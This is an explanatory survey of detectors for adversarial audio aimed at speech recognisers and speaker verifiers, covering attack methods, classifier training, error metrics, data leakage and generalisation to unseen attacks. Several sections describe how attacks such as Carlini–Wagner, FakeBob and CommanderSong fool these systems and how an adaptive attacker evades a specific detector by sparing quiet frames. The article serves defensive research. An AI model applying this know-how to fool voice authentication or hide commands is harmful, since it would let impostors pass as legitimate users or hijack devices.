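# Detecting adversarial audio with auxiliary classifiers and replay-attack detectors

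## What is adversarial audio, and what must a detector decide?

Adversarial audio is sound that an attacker has altered to make a machine give a chosen output, while people hear something else or nothing suspicious. A phone might open a web page when it hears a noise that its owner takes for static, or a bank's telephone system might accept a stranger as a customer. The target is either a speech recogniser, which turns speech into text, or a speaker verifier, which decides whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be.

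An operator can respond to adversarial audio by changing the recogniser, usually by training it on adversarial examples. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, argued against this, partly because such training can lower accuracy on ordinary speech. A detector is a separate test that leaves the recogniser unchanged and labels each incoming recording as adversarial or as genuine speech, meaning unaltered speech from a legitimate user.

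### How a recording becomes a decision

Digital audio is a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second. A typical speech recogniser filters out frequencies that speech does not use, cuts the rest into frames of about 20 milliseconds, and reduces each frame to a few features. The usual features are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which roughly capture the properties that matter most to human hearing. For each frame, a neural network then assigns a probability to every letter, and a decoder turns these probabilities into text.

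DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked, works on 50 frames per second. Its symbols are the letters, the space and a blank. The decoder merges repeated symbols and then drops the blanks, so that seven frames reading "l l o – c k k" become "lock". Many frame sequences reduce to the same phrase p, and the probability of the phrase is the sum over all of them:

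Pr(p | x) = Σ over π of [ y₁(π₁) × y₂(π₂) × … × y_N(π_N) ]

Here x is the recording, π is any sequence of N symbols that reduces to p, and yᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to symbol πᵢ in frame i. The transcript C(x) is the phrase with the highest probability, or the best one that a limited search finds. So the output is "lock" only if no other phrase scores higher, and the calculation doesn't include what a person would hear.

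A speaker verifier begins in much the same way, but instead of producing text, it condenses the recording into a vector that describes the voice. It then compares this vector with one from an earlier enrolment recording and accepts the speaker if the similarity score is at or above a fixed threshold. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, write this rule as f(xₑ, x) ≥ τ, where xₑ is the enrolment recording, x is the new recording, f is the similarity score and τ is the threshold.

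### What a small perturbation does

Most attacks start from an ordinary recording x and add a perturbation δ:

x′ = x + δ, with |δ| < ε

The bound ε limits how much any single sample value in the recording may change. In a targeted attack on a speech recogniser, the attacker wants C(x′) = t, where t is a phrase the attacker chose. Against a verifier, the attacker starts with a voice the system would reject, f(xₑ, x) < τ, and wants f(xₑ, x′) ≥ τ. Untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong output, matter less for transcription because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, a misspelled word is of little use to an attacker.

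A small δ can suffice because the input contains thousands of numbers, and the effects of changing each one slightly add up. Training a neural network depends on calculating how its output responds to small changes, and an attacker can apply the same calculation to the input. Carlini and Wagner found that a single step in the most promising direction is not enough to produce a chosen phrase, because the feature extraction and the network respond in a strongly non-linear way. The attacker can produce the phrase by taking many small steps instead.

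Their perturbations had a mean level of −31 decibels relative to the original recording, which puts the peak of δ at about 3% of the peak of x. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. But the bound only approximates what people notice. Abdullah and colleagues argue that the ear does not respond linearly, so a numerically small change can still be jarring. Listening tests are better evidence, but not every attack is reported with them.

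Detection is difficult because the detector receives one recording and has no clean copy of x to compare it with. It must decide whether δ is present from that recording or from how the recogniser responds to it.

### The attacks that researchers use as tests

Five attacks from 2016 to 2019 come up again and again in work on detectors.

Hidden voice commands are the oldest of them, and they fit the formula least well because they sound like noise rather than an innocent recording. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, made one version without any knowledge of the recogniser's workings and played it to phones running Google's speech recognition. The phones recognised 60% of the mangled commands, against 85% of normal ones, and people understood 41% against 81%. A second version used full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. Sphinx transcribed one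 such command correctly in 82 of 100 playbacks from a loudspeaker half a metre away, while only 1 of 377 human transcriptions captured the meaning. The same paper includes an early detector, a classifier with 99.8% accuracy on these attacks, but sounds that most listeners did not take for speech are probably much easier to detect than a perturbation at −31 decibels.

The genetic attack in *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) works on one-second clips of single words such as "yes" and "stop". It searches by trial and selection, guided by the probabilities that the recogniser returns. It reached the chosen wrong word in 87% of attempts, and listeners still gave the original word for 89% of the successful clips. The attack takes little computation and became a standard source of test data. The detector experiments in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples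 Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018) and *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) both start from 1,800 such clips, 20 for each pair of spoken word and target word. In the noise-flooding work, the researchers reasonably dropped 128 clips that failed to fool the recogniser, so the detector's results cover only successful attacks, on a system that recognises only a handful of words.

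The Carlini–Wagner attack made it possible to target whole sentences. Carlini and Wagner took 100 clips from a public speech collection, chose ten wrong transcripts for each, and got DeepSpeech to output every one exactly. Playing the file through a loudspeaker destroys the false transcript, and so does adding random noise too weak to change the transcript of ordinary speech. Several detectors exploit this fragility. But Carlini and Wagner also built examples that survive added noise, using a perturbation about 10 decibels louder, and others that survive MP3 compression, using one about 15 decibels louder.

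*CommanderSong* (2018) describes songs with embedded voice commands that work over the air and can reach devices through YouTube or radio. The attack required full knowledge of the open-source recogniser it targeted, Kaldi. The songs also fooled iFLYTEK, a commercial recogniser, but not DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFLYTEK's system derived from Kaldi. They put the attack's range at about 1.5 metres.

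FakeBob, introduced in *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019), is the usual test attack for speaker verification. It assumes an attacker who sees only the verifier's scores and decisions, and who must estimate the hidden threshold and push the score over it. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on open-source systems while changing each sample in the recording by at most 0.2% of full scale. It needed fewer than 2,500 queries on average against Talentedsoft, a commercial system. However, the experiments used only five target speakers and four impostors, and the researchers had set the open-source thresholds so loosely that the verifiers already accepted more than 10% of ordinary impostors. The paper reports that a stricter setting changed little.

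Slow preparation seems a weak limit on the real-world use of adversarial audio, because the attacker does the work in advance. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022), a survey, does count it as a limit for FakeBob, which took about 4 minutes to prepare one example on one type of system and 38 on another. But some of the hidden voice commands took more than 30 hours to make and then worked on the same loudspeaker as often as they were played.

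Some of the systems in these experiments are now dated. Sphinx relied on hidden Markov models, a statistical method that neural networks had already displaced when *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the field. Neural systems are also vulnerable. For AdvSV 2.0, a 2025 collection of about 630,000 adversarial recordings, Wang and colleagues attacked four neural speaker verifiers that erred on only 1 to 2% of ordinary comparisons. Every attack succeeded when the attacker knew the verifier and could feed it files directly.

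### What the attacker knows and how the sound arrives

A white-box attacker knows everything about the recogniser, including its internal parameters. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge but can usually send recordings and see the output. Papers use the term "black-box" for attackers who see quite different amounts of output. The genetic attack and FakeBob both need numerical scores, but some commercial services return only a decision. The attacker then has to prepare the recording on a substitute system and hope that it transfers to the target.

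The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial audio made against one model also fools another. Abdullah and colleagues found in 2020 that optimised attacks on speech recognisers almost never transfer, even between two copies of one model that differ only in the randomness of their training. Wang and colleagues found that attacks on speaker verifiers do transfer. Recordings made against one verifier fooled a different one in 11 to 78% of cases, and recordings made against three verifiers at once fooled a fourth in 67 to 89%. The difference in task may explain much of this, because an attack on a speech recogniser has to produce a whole phrase, while an attack on a speaker verifier only has to push one score past a threshold.

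An adaptive attacker also knows the detector. Many experiments give the attacker full knowledge of the recogniser but none of the detector, which favours the detector. If the detector assigns each recording a suspicion score s and raises an alarm at a threshold θ, an adaptive attacker looks for a δ that satisfies both C(x′) = t and s(x′) < θ. Abdullah and colleagues treat success against non-adaptive attackers as the minimum that a defence must achieve.

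An attack's success also depends on how the audio is delivered. In a digital attack, the adversarial audio arrives unaltered as a file or data stream. In a physical attack, a loudspeaker plays it and a microphone picks it up, and the equipment, the room and background noise all alter the perturbation. Telephone lines also degrade the signal. Playback weakens some attacks much more than others. Wang and colleagues found that white-box success against a verifier called RawNet fell from 100% to an average of 33.5% after playback, but stayed at 100% against another, ECAPA. When the attack took a simulation of the playback into account, success against RawNet rose to 66.9%. They recorded in a soundproof studio with the phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker, so attacks would presumably succeed less often in a living room.

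### Where a detector can sit

The simplest place for a detector is in front of the recogniser, where it examines only the sound and blocks whatever it flags. Because it needs nothing from the recogniser, an operator can put it before a commercial service whose workings are secret. An auxiliary classifier, a separate model that labels recordings as genuine or adversarial, can work this way. So can a replay detector, which looks for signs that a sound came from a loudspeaker rather than a live person. Another survey, *Sok* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), splits voice-controlled systems into four layers, from the microphone up to the services that carry out commands. It classes most defences as specific to one layer, but names this kind of liveness check as one that can protect the whole system. However, a replay detector can't catch a digital attack, because no loudspeaker is involved.

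A detector that runs beside the recogniser uses the recogniser's outputs as evidence. Wang and colleagues describe the current mainstream design for speaker verification, in which one module removes possible perturbations from the recording and the verifier scores both the original and the cleaned copy. Genuine speech should score about the same both times, while an adversarial recording should score much lower after cleaning. This requires at least one extra run of the verifier for each recording. The method also assumes that the attacker targeted this particular verifier. If the perturbation was made for a different one, the score changes less and the detector misses more attacks.

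The remaining option is to read the recogniser's internal values, such as the letter probabilities for each frame, before the decoder reduces them to a single transcript. These values contain more information than the transcript. But only someone with access to the model can build such a detector, and it will probably need rebuilding whenever the model changes.

### Counting a detector's errors

Wherever it sits, a detector almost always computes a suspicion score s(x) for a recording x and flags the recording if s(x) ≥ θ, where θ is a chosen threshold. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine speech that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of adversarial recordings that it lets through. Raising θ lowers the false rejection rate but increases the miss rate.

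Take ten invented recordings with these scores:

| Recordings | Suspicion scores |
|---|---|
| Genuine speech | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 |
| Adversarial audio | 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95 |

Three possible thresholds give three different detectors:

| Threshold θ | Genuine speech flagged | False rejection rate | Adversarial audio let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
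| 0.45 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.65 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal, here 20% at θ = 0.45. The area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial recording scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The adversarial recording scores higher in 22 of the 5 × 5 = 25 possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 22/25 = 0.88. In the other three pairs, the adversarial recording scoring 0.30 falls below the genuine ones scoring 0.35 and 0.60, and the adversarial recording scoring 0.55 falls below the genuine one scoring 0.60.

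An AUC of 0.88 sounds respectable, yet an operator who cannot afford to turn away any of these genuine users has to set θ above 0.60, and then misses two attacks in five. Single-number summaries hide this kind of thing. Accuracy is worse, because it also depends on the mix of recordings in the test: if 99 in 100 are genuine, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. (How rare attacks are in real use also determines how many alarms are false.)

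An EER can also make a detector look better than it would be in practice, because the operator has to fix the threshold before the attacks arrive. Wang and colleagues chose their threshold on separate validation recordings. Their baseline, an existing detector, had an EER of 19.8% on the test recordings, but its two actual error rates at the chosen threshold were 12.1% and 30.0%.

Papers differ on which of these two errors they call the false rejection rate. In speaker verification, "false acceptance rate" (FAR) normally means the share of impostors whom the verifier accepts, and "false rejection rate" (FRR) the share of rightful users whom it rejects. Chen and colleagues use the terms this way. The AdvSV 2.0 paper reverses them, using "FAR" for the share of genuine speech that the detector flagged and "FRR" for the share of attacks that it missed. Its results confirm this reading, because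 they break "FAR" down by two speech collections that contain only genuine recordings. The baseline's "FAR" of 12.1% and "FRR" of 30.0% therefore mean that it flagged about one genuine recording in eight and missed three attacks in ten. A reader who applied the usual definitions would wrongly conclude that it rejected three in ten legitimate users and missed about one attack in eight. Interpreting either rate requires checking which recordings make up its denominator.

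## How is a classifier trained on clean and perturbed speech?

The most direct way to get a suspicion score is to generate many adversarial recordings and train a classifier to distinguish them from genuine speech. Researchers have built such classifiers since 2016. Most classify well over 95% of recordings correctly when tested on the same attack they were trained on, though one early baseline did much worse. These accuracies depend in good part on how the researchers assembled the recordings.

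### Making the training set

Researchers start with clean recordings from a public speech collection, a speech recogniser, and an attack to run on it. Some attempts fail, and researchers must decide whether to keep the resulting recordings or drop them, as in the noise-flooding experiments.

In a paired design, the genuine half of the training data consists of the same recordings before the attack, so the perturbation δ should be the only difference between the halves. Using other recordings instead adds more voices and sentences, but the classifier can then also rely on any other differences between the two halves.

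Researchers then split the clips into a training set and a test set. All versions of a source recording have to go in the same set. The genetic attack, for example, can turn one clip of "yes" into nine adversarial clips, one for each of the other words in the experiment. A classifier trained on eight of them may recognise the ninth by its voice and background hum. Splitting by speaker is stricter because it also keeps each voice in only one set.

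Training adjusts the classifier's weights until its output is close to 1 for adversarial audio and close to 0 for genuine speech. The threshold θ is a separate decision, and the operator should make it on recordings that played no part in training. *MDD* (2025), which describes a detector for speaker verifiers, gives a rule that needs only genuine speech:

θ = the smallest τ for which the share of held-out genuine recordings with s(x) > τ is no more than the target

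With 1,000 held-out recordings and a target of 1%, at most ten of them may score above θ. This fixes the false rejection rate in advance, at least for speech that resembles the held-out recordings, but it doesn't control the miss rate. (It is also possible to do the training itself on genuine speech alone, as Wang and colleagues did.)

### Turning sound into features

Most of these classifiers work on features instead of raw samples, usually starting from a spectrogram. To make one, software cuts the recording into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and uses a Fourier transform to calculate each frame's energy at each frequency. Placed side by side, these energy values form a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other.

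Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) compress this picture. The calculation groups the frequencies into M bands, narrow at the bottom and wide at the top, because human hearing separates low pitches more finely. It then takes the logarithm of the energy Eₘ in each band and combines the results:

cₙ = Σ over m of [ log(Eₘ) × cos(πn(m − ½) / M) ]

Low-n coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum, and high-n coefficients describe finer ripples. The detectors below keep the first 24 or 40 coefficients.

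Because of the logarithm, a perturbation that speech drowns out can still show up clearly between words. Suppose a perturbation adds 0.01 units of energy to one band. In a loud vowel with an energy of 10, the natural logarithm rises by only 0.001. In a pause with an energy of 0.0001, it rises by about 4.6. However, the wide upper bands blur any trace that occupies only a few high frequencies.

### A network trained on two attacks

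In *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*, Samizade, Tan and colleagues (2019) followed this procedure for two attacks. For the white-box set, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack on DeepSpeech. They took 300 clips lasting 1–2, 3–4 or 6–7 seconds from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings. They attacked each clip once for each of three target sentences, which ranged from "Open all doors" to a 14-word request for a restaurant table. This gave 900 adversarial clips, to which they added 900 genuine clips from other recordings in the same length ranges. For the black-box set, they used the genetic attack on one-word commands. They took 20 clips of each of ten commands and targeted nine wrong commands with each clip. This gave 1,800 adversarial clips, to which they added 1,800 other genuine ones.

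Their classifier is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights over its input and so responds to local patterns. The input is a table of 40 MFCCs for each of 698 frames, the length of the longest clip, with zeros filling the remainder for shorter clips. The grids cover just two frames by two coefficients, because the researchers wanted the network to react to very small changes. They trained it on three quarters of the material, kept the sources of the adversarial training and test clips apart, and repeated every experiment ten times. The average accuracies were:

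| Training attack | Accuracy on white-box set | Accuracy on black-box set |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 99.31% | 82.07% |
| Black-box | 48.76% | 98.42% |
| Both | 95.53% | 96.41% |

Samizade and colleagues report only accuracy, but because half of the clips are genuine, accuracy limits the possible false rejection and miss rates. At 99.31% accuracy, the false rejection rate can't exceed about 1.4%. At 82.07%, at least one of the two rates must be about 18% or higher. Training on both attacks is a compromise that raises the error on the white-box set from 0.7% to 4.5%.

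When the researchers left one of the three target sentences out of training, the network still correctly classified more than 99% of clips with that target, so it had not simply learned the target sentences. It also detected the white-box attack slightly better than the genetic attack, even though the white-box attack changes the recording less. The researchers suggest that the white-box perturbation has a regular pattern, while the genetic attack leaves something closer to ordinary noise.

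A classifier trained on the black-box set performed at chance on the white-box set. Samizade and colleagues conclude that the two perturbations are quite different, which seems right, but the padding may also have contributed. A one-second command fills about 100 of the 698 frames, and the rest are zeros. A network trained only on such commands has therefore never received sound in those later frames, where the longer white-box clips contain it.

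### Detectors for hidden commands and for speaker verifiers

"Hidden Voice Commands" (2016) used a much simpler classifier, logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability. The features were averages and standard deviations, over each recording, of quantities such as energy, the spectrum's centre of gravity and the MFCCs. The researchers mixed background noise into both halves of the training material so that the classifier could not tell them apart by noise alone.

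The classifier achieved its 99.8% accuracy in a test on attack commands made without knowledge of the recogniser, where it rejected 0.2% of genuine commands. When the researchers tested it on other audio, it rejected only 0.8% of 569 recordings of people with various English accents, a good result for a collection it was not trained on. But it detected only 69% of 51 attack commands made with full knowledge of the Sphinx recogniser, a version of the attack that was also absent from its training set.

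Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification*, built a convolutional network to detect adversarial audio aimed at speaker verifiers, modelled on the image classifier VGG. They paired each of about 4,500 genuine utterances with one adversarial counterpart, and used 30 speakers for training and 10 others for testing. The network takes 24 MFCCs per frame as input. After the convolutional layers, it computes the mean and standard deviation over time, so it can handle recordings of any length without padding.

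The experiments used two perturbation methods. The basic iterative method (BIM) changes every value in the input slightly, while the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) changes one value at a time, always the one with the most effect on the verifier's score. When the detector was trained and tested on the same method, its equal error rate (EER) was 0.18% for BIM and 0.46% for JSMA. A detector trained on JSMA had an EER of 10.15% on BIM, and one trained on BIM had an EER of 50.55% on JSMA, no better than chance. Training on both methods kept the EER below 1% for each.

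The strength of the training perturbations also mattered. A detector trained on faint BIM perturbations was 99.83% accurate when tested on strong ones, but a detector trained on strong perturbations was only 48.61% accurate on faint ones. Accuracy was also 48.61% when a detector trained on the strongest JSMA perturbations was tested on the faintest, and when the detector trained on BIM was tested on JSMA. In all three cases the detector probably called every recording genuine, which would make 48.61% the share of genuine recordings in the test. Li and colleagues recommend training on faint perturbations.

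Fixing the threshold in advance lowered accuracy here too. When the researchers trained a detector on attacks against one type of verifier and tested it on attacks against another, its accuracy was only 72.45%, although its EER was 6.27%. An operator would need examples of the new attack to know how far to move the threshold.

Li and colleagues added their perturbations directly to the MFCCs rather than to the audio. They chose this as the most severe case, in which the attacker has access to the verifier's input. But their detector takes the same kind of features as input, so it receives the perturbation unaltered. An attacker who has to send a recording may leave a different trace, and these figures don't show whether the detector would find it.

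### Why one baseline did so badly

*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) reported that a trained classifier had AUCs of 0.712 on Common Voice and 0.645 on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. These results look strange given this background. The classifier was a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with a single layer of 64 units. An LSTM reads a recording in order and carries information forward.

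The difference in measures does not explain the gap. If Samizade and colleagues' network is right 99.31% of the time on a balanced test, its two error rates add up to about 1.4%. It must then score the adversarial clip above the genuine one in at least 98.6% of pairs, so its AUC is at least 0.986.

The type of attack doesn't explain much either. It helps explain the high figures on hidden commands, which sound like noise, and on Li and colleagues' altered features. But Yang and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack on DeepSpeech with Common Voice clips, and Samizade and colleagues used the same attack, model and dataset for the same task.

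The amount of data is a more plausible explanation. Yang and colleagues attacked 50 files from each collection, while the later work used 300 source clips and 900 adversarial versions. Features may matter too. Samizade and colleagues gave their network 40 MFCCs per frame, but the sentence that introduces the LSTM mentions no features. If the LSTM worked on raw samples, it would probably have needed far more than a few dozen recordings. The small filters of a convolutional network are also well suited to detecting faint local traces, which an LSTM has to retain over hundreds of frames.

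Yang and colleagues also had little reason to improve the LSTM, because they used it as a comparison for their own method, the temporal dependency check. Data size is probably the largest factor, but neither paper varied one factor while holding the others fixed. Part of the gap could also exist because something besides the perturbation made Samizade and colleagues' adversarial clips easy to recognise.

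### What does the classifier learn?

It is hard to tell from a trained network's weights which trace it relies on. Chen (2022), in *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*, avoided this problem by choosing the trace by hand. (This Chen is not one of the FakeBob authors.) The FakeBob perturbation is much like white noise, spread evenly across the whole recording and all frequencies. Speech has pauses and usually little energy at the highest frequencies, so there is almost no speech to mask the perturbation in the upper frequencies during a pause.

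The detector, MEH-FEST, measures only this:

E = min over m of [ Σ over k of |S(k, m)|² ]

S(k, m) is the Fourier transform of frame m at frequency k, and the sum covers 7 to 8 kilohertz, the top of the frequency range in these recordings. In Chen's example, E was 0.0000077 before the attack and at least 0.0019 after it, about 250 times as large. The threshold, 0.000152, is the average E of genuine recordings plus three standard deviations, so setting it requires no adversarial audio.

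MEH-FEST rejected none of 120 genuine test recordings. It missed one of 1,872 FakeBob recordings made against one type of verifier, and that recording had not fooled the verifier. It caught every FakeBob recording made against a second type. Each check took about 3 milliseconds. A detector that relies on a single number can therefore match or beat a trained network, as long as the attack leaves the specific trace that the number measures.

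The calculation also gives the noise level at which the method should stop working. If the perturbation is white noise with standard deviation σ, E is about 2,057σ² for a five-second recording, which equals the threshold when σ = 0.000272. FakeBob's usual setting produces a σ more than five times as large in the frame that matters.

The evidence is more limited than the error rates suggest. All the recordings come from nine speakers, and Chen split the recordings at random. The noisiest genuine test recording had an E of 0.000151, just under the threshold. The detector rejected none of the 120 genuine recordings, which is statistically compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 2.5%. Chen had not yet tested the detector on sound played through the air, where a noisy microphone could also add noise to the pauses in genuine speech. An ordinary telephone line removes all sound above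 4 kilohertz, including everything the detector measures.

*NCCR* (2025) retests MEH-FEST on two speaker recognition networks. The AUC was about 0.98 for FakeBob, but between 0.69 and 0.86 for three other attacks. A network trained only on FakeBob might well learn much the same features that MEH-FEST detects. Its test score on FakeBob would then be just as high, but a poor guide to how well it detects the other attacks.

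### When the attacker knows the fingerprint

Chen also tested attackers who know how MEH-FEST works. The simplest way to evade it is to make the perturbation fainter. At one eighth of the usual limit, MEH-FEST missed 93% of the FakeBob recordings, as the formula predicts. But the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 42%, and adding a little random noise to every incoming recording reduced it to 7%. The noise raised the verifier's equal error rate only from 6.2% to 6.6%.

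The other response is to leave the quietest frame alone, so that E stays as it was in the original recording. A defender can then look at the second-quietest frame, the attacker can spare that one too, and so on. Chen measured how this contest develops when the detector always looks one frame further than the attacker:

| Quiet frames the attacker spares | Attack success | False rejection rate | Miss rate |
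|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 20 | 86.8% | 2.5% | 60.3% |
| 30 | 85.4% | 0% | 100% |
| 50 | 76.9% | 5.8% | 100% |

The threshold rule causes part of the collapse because it gives unsuitable values when the detector uses louder frames. With a threshold that Chen picked by hand after examining these cases, the false rejection and miss rates were 5.8% and 0.4% at 20 spared frames, but about 34% and 32% at 50.

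The good results in the upper rows depend on the defender knowing how many frames the attacker has left unperturbed. The attack evades any version of the detector that examines no more than that number of frames, and the attacker loses almost nothing by leaving ten unperturbed. An attacker who can respond to the defender's choice of detector therefore has a clear advantage, although Chen shows that a defender who correctly anticipates the response can counter it.

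### How the label can leak

A classifier will use anything that separates clean from perturbed speech in its training data, even if it is unrelated to the attack. Shared source recordings are the best-known problem. Splitting the data by source solves it but does not remove other clues.

When attack software perturbs a clip and writes a new file, it may also round the samples differently, clip the peaks or change the volume. If the genuine files come straight from the collection, the classifier can learn to recognise the software by these changes. MP3 compression is a similar hazard because it discards faint sounds. A genuine clip that was once an MP3 may therefore have unnaturally clean pauses, which will make any added noise unusually easy to find.

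Clip length can also reveal the label. If the adversarial clips tend to be longer than the genuine ones, a classifier can separate them by the amount of zero padding alone. Samizade and colleagues guarded against this by using the same length groups for genuine and adversarial clips. But they took the two kinds of clips from different recordings, and in every experiment the adversarial ones had passed through attack software. Their results can't rule out that the classifier detected artifacts of that software rather than the adversarial perturbation.

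To check whether the classifier has learned to detect traces of the software that produced the perturbed clips, the researcher runs the genuine clips through that software with the perturbation set to zero and sees whether the classifier still tells them from the originals. A harder test replaces the perturbation with ordinary noise of equal energy. A classifier that flags those clips too has learned to detect noise, and it would reject users who speak on a busy street.

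### Classifiers from 2025 and 2026

The classifier in *NCCR* takes its features from the recogniser, measuring how much the network is disturbed by random noise added to the input, on the theory that adversarial audio is less stable than genuine speech. When trained on either of two other attacks, it detected FakeBob with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.96. That is below MEH-FEST's 0.98, but the AUC stayed above 0.94 for all four attacks in the test. All four were digital attacks, and the comparison gives AUCs but no false rejection rates.

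Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, document their experiment more fully, and they make the harder comparison with ordinary noise. They use WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, two models that learn general features of speech from unlabelled recordings. Each has 12 layers, and each layer represents a frame of sound as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. For every point z, the researchers estimate its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID):

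LID(z) = −1 / [ average over i < k of log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]

Here rᵢ is the distance from z to its i-th nearest neighbour, and k is the number of neighbours considered. The formula measures how quickly the number of neighbours increases as the search radius grows. The result is about 1 for points spread evenly along a line and about 2 for points spread evenly over a flat surface. Adversarial perturbations tend to push frames into regions where this value is higher. Averaging over the frames gives one number for each of the 12 layers, and logistic regression turns these numbers into a score.

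The test used 918 utterances, and all versions of an utterance stayed on the same side of each split. The genuine class consisted of speech with random noise, with the babble of a crowd or with a second talker. The researchers matched these to the attacks by signal-to-noise ratio, though they capped the random noise, so it was weaker than the attacks at the loudest settings. For WavLM, they report how much of this noisy speech the detector rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the adversarial recordings. One attack scrambles the model's internal features, and the other aims to spoil the transcript:

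| Speech level above perturbation | Feature attack: success | Feature attack: false rejection rate | Transcript attack: success | Transcript attack: false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10 dB | 99% | 1% | 80% | 1% |
| 20 dB | 73% | 0% | 28% | 20% |
| 30 dB | 18% | 0% | 4% | 43% |
| 40 dB | 3% | 11% | 1% | 60% |

The detector works best where the attacks do the most damage, and many of its errors at 30 and 40 decibels involve recordings that would have done no harm. However, both attacks are untargeted, so this experiment does not show how well the detector would work against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which can make a speech recognizer output a sentence the attacker chose, using a very faint perturbation.

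Across both models, the AUC ranged from 0.78 to 1.00. The separate figures for wav2vec 2.0 are hard to use because the two attacks seem to be swapped in one of the tables. At 20 decibels, the transcript attack succeeds on 78% of utterances in one table but raises the word error rate by only 5 percentage points in another. By the paper's definition, each success requires a rise of at least 20 points, so the two figures can't both be right.

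Data leakage may also have inflated these scores. Before measuring distances, Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues rescale the points separately for each condition (a combination of model, perturbation type and noise level), and they look for neighbours within that condition. If the 12 detection features are calculated this way, they already use the information that the classifier is supposed to find. An operator who receives a single recording does not know its condition and would have to rescale every recording in the same way, which could lower the scores.

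## Can a detector recognise attacks it was not trained on?

A classifier that works almost perfectly on the attacks in its training set can fail completely on a new one, as Li and colleagues found when they changed the perturbation method. No training set can contain every attack, so some researchers train on as wide a range of attacks as they can, while others train on genuine speech alone. In the better tests with unseen attacks, both approaches reach equal error rates of roughly 4 to 15%, but these tests cover only a few families of attack.

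### Why two-class detectors overfit

A two-class detector, trained on both genuine and adversarial recordings, can learn to rely on a feature that only one attack produces. If a new attack doesn't produce that feature, the detector will label the adversarial recordings as genuine.

Perturbations differ a lot from one attack to another. In *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) trained a network to identify which of eight attacks had produced a perturbation, and it was right 86% of the time. Another network, trained to identify which of four speaker recognisers the attacker had targeted, was right 72% of the time, where guessing would give about 25%. Most of the confusion between attacks involved closely related ones, such as two versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds a perturbation in many small steps and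 keeps it within a size limit. The two versions measure that size differently.

A detector's accuracy on unfamiliar attacks depends partly on how the targeted verifier compares voices. Li and colleagues found that accuracy dropped on only one of their three verifiers when that type was new to the detector. That verifier used a different scoring method from the other two. A detector trained on attacks against it was more than 99% accurate on all three, so the choice of training target can greatly affect accuracy.

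Playback changes the perturbation again. Wang and colleagues found that one attack on the RawNet verifier succeeded 21.6% of the time with one combination of loudspeaker and phone, and 48.3% with another, so the perturbation must have reached the verifier in different forms.

Detectors of synthetic speech have the same weakness. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that they performed worse on speech from eight recent generators absent from their training data, and attributes this to their reliance on narrow cues from particular generators.

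### Training on many attacks

In *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Villalba, Joshi and colleagues trained a network on eight attacks against a speaker identification system, which picks a speaker from a fixed list. They chose the strength and other settings of each attack at random and kept only the recordings that fooled the system. The network condenses a recording into ten numbers, which they call an attack signature.

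When trained on all eight attacks, the network misclassified 1.2% of genuine speech as an attack, and between 0.9% and 2.8% of each attack as genuine speech. It also worked fairly well on attacks on speaker verification, where the speakers were new, misclassifying 5.9% of genuine speech and between 1.4% and 4.5% of each attack.

The researchers then trained new networks without the three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works. (This is the version for speaker recognisers, not the attack on DeepSpeech.) They gave the system pairs of recordings and asked whether both contained the same kind of attack:

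| What the system had to match | EER, known attacks | EER, unknown attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack algorithm and measure of size | 12.6% | 41.5% |
| Measure of size only | 7.8% | 36.6% |
| Loudness relative to speech | 7.9% | 44.2% |

Chance is 50%, so the signatures carried little information about attacks that the network had not trained on.

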